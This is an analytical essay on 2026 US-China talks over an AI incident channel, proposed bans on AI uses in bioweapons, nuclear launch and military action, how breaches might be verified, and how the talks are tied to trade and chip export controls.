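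One way to tell a working channel from a symbolic one is to look for signed procedures and practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on AI governance, including whether they have signed an arrangement to share information about AI risks with another country and whether they take part in joint exercises. The September announcement would probably not count as a signed arrangement, since the two governments published separate statements. A signature is an imperfect measure, because calls went unanswered even on some lines covered by formal agreements between China and the United States.

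Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argued on the day of the White House announcement that the two countries need a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. Cold War history partly supports this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes the management of Cold War crises partly to channels the two sides had built over decades and partly to leaders having hours, not seconds, to decide. American and Chinese officials may have less time to build the habit, and a fast cyberattack may not leave them hours to decide.

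## Agreeing on what AI may not be used for

With an incident channel, each government can keep using AI as it likes and only has to decide what to tell the other when something goes wrong. A ban is more demanding because it limits what a government does. For example, if the United States and China agreed that neither would let AI decide on a nuclear launch, both would have to design their command systems to comply, and each would want to know whether the other had. A ban therefore needs a clear definition of the forbidden conduct and some way to detect breaches, while a notice can be useful without either because it only shares information.

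The more tempting a ban is to break, the more likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 20 units by cheating and lose 100 if the other side caught it. It would still benefit from cheating if the chance of getting caught were below 20%. If it would gain only 1 unit, any chance above 1% would be enough to deter it. Some bans can therefore hold with hardly any inspection, because neither side much wants to do what they forbid.

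### What Bessent told Axios

On 3 October, Russian-language news outlets reported that Bessent thought the two countries could agree on prohibited uses of AI. They took this from the Axios interview in which he also talked about Kimi. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) dates the interview to Friday 2 October. Brown's article on the interview does not include the remark. The Russian-language outlets translated it, so his original wording may have differed slightly.

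Vesti.az's *Бессент* (2026), an Azerbaijani report based on the Russian state agency TASS, and RIA Novosti's *Бессент исключил предоставление Китаю доступа к американским технологиям ИИ* (2026) also give different versions of what the interviewer had asked. A third report, Мамров's *Axios: США и Китай могут согласовать запретные сферы использования моделей ИИ* (2026), appeared on the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru.

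| Report | The question | Bessent on sharing | Bessent on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesti.az, from TASS | Should the two countries exchange information about the capabilities of the models they are developing? | Probably not | They can agree on what models should not do |
| RIA Novosti | Could China get access to American AI technology? | It probably won't happen | They can agree on what models should not do |
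| Мамров | Not given | He ruled out a direct exchange of data on the newest capabilities | They can agree on specific limits for models |

"Ruled out" is too strong, since both reports that quote his answer include the word "probably". RIA Novosti also dropped that word from its headline. The two versions of the question may come from translation. If the interviewer asked about "sharing capabilities", one translator could have understood this as sharing the technology and the other as sharing information about it, though this is only a guess. The difference matters because nobody expects the United States to give China its best models, but a ban on dangerous models would be hard to check without some information about what each side's models can do.

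The phrase "prohibited uses" also goes beyond the quotations. Bessent talked about what models should not do. A rule about that might require developers to build models that refuse to help anyone make a pathogen, while a rule about uses might forbid an army to leave a decision to a machine, however its developer had built it. Bessent may have meant the first kind, since he complained in the same interview that Chinese open models came without guardrails. None of the three reports gives an example.

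If he did mean a rule about models, the United States would have some trouble keeping it, because the government leaves so much to its companies that it can't easily promise China how their models will behave. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of models were voluntary. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." Brown reports, however, that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory goes ahead despite safety concerns.

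His reluctance to share information about capabilities fits his view of the talks. According to International Business Times, he told Axios that the United States must not lose its lead, because it would lose leverage in negotiations with China. His reluctance is also compatible with the exchange of testing methods he announced in November, which need not include results. But a government would need the results to know whether the other was keeping a ban.

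### Two proposals at the Security Council

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Both asked governments to write shared rules, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," he said. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this conflicts with the industry's usual claim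 that it is locked in a race.

Roytburg describes Bessent's notification proposal as similar to what Amodei asked for. Bessent announced it three days before the speech, so he was not responding to it. The two governments took the stages in nearly the opposite order, agreeing on a channel for incidents before they had any general list of bans. Starting with a channel may be easier for the United States and China, which only have to connect two offices, than for the whole world, where an alert system has to work among governments that barely deal with each other.

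MacCarthy and Schonander would also start with information and leave red lines until later. They do not want the exchange to become a negotiation in which one side gives something up in return for action by the other. This advice is sensible for any ban that one side might be tempted to break, but less persuasive for a ban on something neither side wants to do. Both sides would give up little by accepting such a ban, and doing so might build some confidence.

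Some speakers at the Council worried about how bans would affect everyone else. Pakistan, a founding member of a new AI organisation led by China, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that powerful AI was a smaller risk than its control by a few companies and countries. The concern is reasonable because nobody can recall a published model, so a rule against models that could help with weapons might easily become a rule against publishing the weights of any very capable model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, would lose much less from such a rule than competitors that publish their weights.

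### Biological weapons

A plain ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little to governments' existing obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons by any method. The United States and China are both members, so either would violate the treaty if it used AI to design a biological weapon.

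The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for more than 15 years. Western governments learned its true scale largely from scientists who defected. A government could hide the AI part of such work even more easily, because it happens on ordinary computers and models that help design vaccines can use much of the same knowledge. Foreign intelligence services might notice a suspicious laboratory, but they would have little chance of seeing what its staff had asked a model.

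A new agreement could achieve more if it covered the models. The two governments might promise, for example, that no company in their country would release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Outsiders could then test for a breach. Some evidence suggests that testers in both countries could agree on the results. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie recommends that the two countries start by discussing such tests, which it compares to crash tests for cars.

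Checking would be easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so American officials could examine many leading Chinese models without asking permission. Chinese officials could test a closed American model only through its maker's service, where the maker can see their questions and block them. They could not test a model that an American company used only internally. China might fairly object that such a ban would expose its companies to far more inspection than American companies would face. The objection would be stronger if Bessent meant that the United States would not share information about capabilities.

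The agreement would also have to specify which version of a model to test, since users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards. If testers examined only the original version, developers could easily comply, but the ban would protect people less. Testing altered versions as well might force the two governments to ban almost any open-weight model with enough knowledge of biology. China would be unlikely to accept this, because much of its standing in AI depends on open models.

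A third kind of breach involves neither government, as when a terrorist in either country uses a model to work on a pathogen. It would make more sense to treat this as an incident to report than as a breach by the state, unless the state knew about it and did nothing.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The clearest statement so far about a forbidden use of AI came from Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for caution in developing military AI. Both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their readouts, so neither can easily deny it. But the statement is political, defines no terms and does not provide for inspections.

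A system that could order a launch with no human decision would be an obvious breach. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data, reports incoming missiles, and recommends a counterstrike to a president who has ten minutes to respond. The president still decides, but if nobody has time to check the software's assessment, human control may be only formal. The Lima statement does not specify how much time or independent information a leader must have.

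The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an example of this difficulty. It entered service in the 1980s and could pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to take the last step after the system's sensors detected signs of an attack. One could argue that the crew still controlled the decision, or that they only completed a procedure the machine had started. The public learned the details only after the Cold War.

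Outsiders could rarely detect a breach of the Lima statement. Governments can count missile silos from satellite images, but the images don't show who or what has the authority to launch. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and neither government would let the other read the software. A spy or a defector might reveal that a machine could order a launch, but without such a source, the first evidence might be the launch itself.

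Even so, the statement is probably worth more than its lack of verification suggests. Leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision to launch, since a machine that can launch without them can also start a war by mistake or stop obeying them. Either side would be most tempted to break the promise if it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they had time to act, which is the fear that produced Perimeter.

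### Major military action without a human

The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a much wider principle, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

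Bessent described the principle in three ways in one interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules would be very different in practice. American warships carry a gun called Phalanx, which in automatic mode can detect and shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. The first rule might forbid that, but the other two would not, because one defensive shot is hardly a major action. The third rule covers only the launch of an operation, so it would allow a general to order an attack and then leave software to choose the targets for a week. The second rule would probably forbid this.

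"Involved" is also a weak word. Military planners usually distinguish between a person who must approve each attack and one who only watches and can intervene, but the word covers both, and arguably also someone who switches a system on in the morning. China has favoured a narrow view of what counts as autonomous. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them partly as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which would exclude any weapon with an off switch.

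The Chinese readout of the meeting records Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, but no agreement on military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account shows Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific agreed safety mechanism. Chinese officials may think that "under human control" already covers military decisions. Or the two presidents may have exchanged a general sentiment that Bessent made sound more definite. Both governments published the commitment after Lima, so China does not seem to object in principle to putting one in a readout. Its absence this time suggests that the Shenzhen understanding was looser, though it does not show that Bessent invented it.

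Trump's remark to NBC about "minimum guardrails", which BigGo Finance reported, does not establish whether the two governments agreed on the military principle. He could have meant that principle, but he also said that he and Xi had not defined "minimum", which would be odd if they had just agreed on a specific limit. It seems safest to treat the principle as an understanding that one government has described and the other has not confirmed.

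A breach would usually be hard to detect. If drones attacked a port, the victims would know that they had been attacked but not whether an officer had approved the targets. The attacker would probably refuse to show its records because they would reveal how its forces work, and any records it did show might have been altered. Very fast or closely coordinated attacks might suggest that software was in charge, but a human could have approved the whole plan beforehand. Breaches involving cyber operations would be even harder to identify, because the two governments would first have to agree on when a hack counts as a "major military action".

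The temptation to cheat is also greater than with nuclear launches. Waiting for a human takes time, and armies expect speed to decide some battles. If one side believed the other had handed its air defences or drone fleets over to software, it would want to do the same. Because of this temptation, this ban most needs a way to detect cheating, and there is no known plan for one.

A ban of this kind could also discourage warnings. If a software fault caused an American military AI system to attack a Chinese ship, reporting the accident might amount to admitting a breach of the ban, which would give US officials another reason to stay silent. The two governments could avoid this by forbidding only the deliberate use of AI without human control, and by agreeing that a promptly reported accident is not a breach. This would encourage honest reports, but it would also make it easier for a government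 that had broken the ban on purpose to claim that the breach was an accident.

### Trump, Xi and international rules

Trump has consistently opposed international regulation of AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, in the post saying he wanted to leave AI as it was, he added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He presumably meant that existing law and prosecutors at the US Department of Justice (DOJ) were enough. EconoTimes reports that at the Shenzhen summit he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

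Trump's description of China's position does not match what Chinese leaders have said in public. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month, which has 29 member countries but no major Western democracies. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump was closer to the truth if he meant only that neither government wants to slow its own companies down.

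At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. Roytburg points out that this closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. One of them, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi did not include anything like "demonstrably", which would have required governments to give other countries some evidence of control. Under his wording, each government can judge for itself whether it has kept control.

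Despite their differences, both leaders could accept a ban that applies only to their own armed forces. It would place no rules on American companies and require no new international body, so Trump could agree to it without giving up his opposition to global regulation. Xi could present it as an example of human control. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are both of this kind. Both men would find it much harder to accept a ban that limited which models companies may release. Trump would have to regulate American developers for the sake of an agreement with China, and Xi might have to restrict the open models that China offers to the rest of the world.

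MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping any cooperation between the two countries on regulation separate from the exchange about risks. That would protect the exchange from disputes over rules. Bessent left some room for the agenda to grow when he said on 10 November that advances in SI would increase the need to engage "in new areas of risk management", as ChinaTechNews.com reported.

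## How the AI talks were tied to trade and kept apart from chips

Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated an AI safety measure because he and He Lifeng already ran the economic talks between their countries, and in 2026 their governments added AI to the agenda. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the two men had a few hours in New York to discuss AI, tariffs, rare earths and other economic matters. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply.

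Other American officials could have taken on the subject, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had led the AI discussions at a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina earlier that month. But Bessent was in charge of the talks with China, and he had some goodwill among AI companies because he had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration in the spring.

The US Treasury had also arranged emergency contacts with China before. In August 2024, it and China's central bank exchanged lists of officials to call if financial markets came under stress or a bank's operations broke down. An AI attack on payment systems, the danger that first drew Bessent to the subject, would be that kind of emergency.

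### The trade bargain

The trade talks rest on a truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025. That spring, new US tariffs on most Chinese goods had climbed to 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods to 125%. China had also responded to the tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Busan, China promised to "effectively eliminate" those restrictions and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

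On 23 September, after another meeting with He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, would be extended to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he had also discussed with the Chinese leadership how to formalize the AI dialogue, with a communication line for serious incidents. The same people handled both subjects in the same week, though neither government publicly made one a condition of the other.

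The two sides also agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction. The American goods include farm products, wood and cosmetics, and the Chinese goods include small appliances, toys and decorations, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. At 2024 levels, the cuts would cover roughly a fifth of the approximately $144 billion of goods the United States sold to China and 7% of the approximately $439 billion it bought.

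The new Board of Trade is working out the details. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Greer had mentioned the board and the $30 billion figure in May. A separate Board of Investment handles matters such as American companies' access to the Chinese market. China also plans to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Bessent said in September that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but had fallen short on other farm products.

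The presidents announced no tariff cuts in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that the cuts and a decision on the future of the truce will probably wait for their meeting in Miami in December.

### Why chips stayed out

The September talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, according to Stanciuc. AI chips are specialised processors for training and running models, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. China therefore accepted the incident channel without any public US concession on these controls.

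Excluding chips probably made a quick agreement possible. If the talks had covered them, China could have asked for better chips in exchange for cooperating on safety, and Congress would probably have objected, because many lawmakers think the existing controls are too weak. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, make the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

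Trade negotiators have bargained over technology controls before. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China answered with much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. In Busan each government suspended its new controls for a year. Officials could therefore bring chips back into the talks if both presidents wanted a larger deal, and Bessent said on 23 September 2026 that he had been exploring one with He Lifeng.

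### New controls on both sides

Both governments kept tightening their controls during the talks. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

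China's commerce and science ministries said the draft controls were meant to address the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes. Officials cite much the same dangers as reasons for the incident channel. The controls could also give Beijing bargaining power, as its rare-earth controls did, and keep valuable technology at home, which is compatible with the ministries' stated aim. Because the draft exempts published technology, it would do nothing about open-weight models that criminals already have.

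The draft could create a small problem for the channel. If a Chinese laboratory wanted to send an American hospital technical details of a model that had attacked the hospital, those details might count as an export of restricted technology, depending on the final wording. An exemption for incident reports would solve this. American export controls could cause the same problem for reports sent to China.

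The United States tightened its chip export controls a month later, on the day Trump left for Asia. The controls had applied mainly to physical shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and download the result. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Newsday reports that it took effect at once.

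The rule might also help with incidents, although that is not its purpose. If an AI agent attacked a company from a data centre in Malaysia, investigators could start with a record of who had rented the computers.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its press release states that the text was "written by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The release is dated 15 November, a day before the press reported it. Chips were off the agenda of the AI talks, but Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, also headed a department that was restricting China's access to chips.

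Bessent and Lutnick disagreed publicly just before the rule. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

On 20 November Bessent said the most advanced American AI chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second-tier chip. He said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

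### Whether trade protects the channel or endangers it

The argument for tying AI to trade is that the channel gets powerful sponsors who meet often. Bessent and He Lifeng spoke at least four times between May and September 2026, whereas the Geneva talks never reached a second round. The presidents' unusually frequent meetings also give officials a series of deadlines. KEYT, a California television station, reported in May that Chinese commentators expected the trade and investment boards to reduce miscalculations between the two countries.

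The trade talks give both governments another reason to warn each other about AI incidents. If one side mistook an AI accident for an attack, it might end the trade truce as well as retaliate.

The opposing argument is that a dispute over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks. The truce lasts only until 10 January, and the next dispute might start in Congress, which Bessent does not control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the détente.

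The channel could suffer even if neither country left the talks. Officials who were about to sign a tariff deal might hold back news of an embarrassing accident until afterwards. If Trump's explanation of the Megaspeed delay is correct, an official put off a security measure to protect relations with China. The talks might also leave too little time for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng in November that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy.

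Earlier suspensions give some idea of how much it matters which issue talks are tied to. The best-known case followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five areas unrelated to Taiwan: climate change, drug enforcement, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

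| Quarrel | Talks that stopped | Time until the presidents agreed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| US tariff increase, May 2019 | Trade negotiations | About 7 weeks |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Climate talks | A little over 3 months |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Regular military talks | About 15 months |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Arms control talks | No agreement before Biden left office |

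The climate talks are the most troubling precedent for handling AI apart from other issues. Both governments saw climate change as a shared danger, and American officials had tried to keep the subject separate from the two countries' other disputes. Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned in 2021 that this would not work, saying that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. A separate AI dialogue, justified by shared risks, might have been as easy to suspend as the climate talks were.

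Trade was not on China's list in August 2022, probably in part because breaking off trade talks can quickly cost companies money, while the harm from a few missed climate meetings is hard to see. But the two countries also had few trade negotiations under way, so China had less to suspend. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the talks' subject from other differences between the cases. The 2019 talks may have resumed quickly because Trump badly wanted a deal, and the other cases involved Taiwan, over which Beijing is less willing to compromise.

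In the autumn of 2026, the new chip rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen as planned three days later. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. It is less certain whether the chip dispute affected the AI dialogue, given the lack of news about the November session, but no official has connected the two.

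On balance, the link with trade has probably helped so far. It brought the proposal to both presidents within days, and the alternatives have a worse record of surviving quarrels. But the dialogue and the channel need different kinds of protection. Ministers can postpone a discussion of testing methods for seven weeks without much harm, while a warning about a cyberattack in progress would be useless by then. Each government is also most likely to misread an accident when the two have stopped talking.

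Russia and the United States have kept warning each other while a larger agreement failed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States and China could likewise put the channel's rules in a short, separate document in which each promises to keep sending and receiving warnings if other talks stop. Bessent and He Lifeng could still negotiate that document alongside the tariff cuts.
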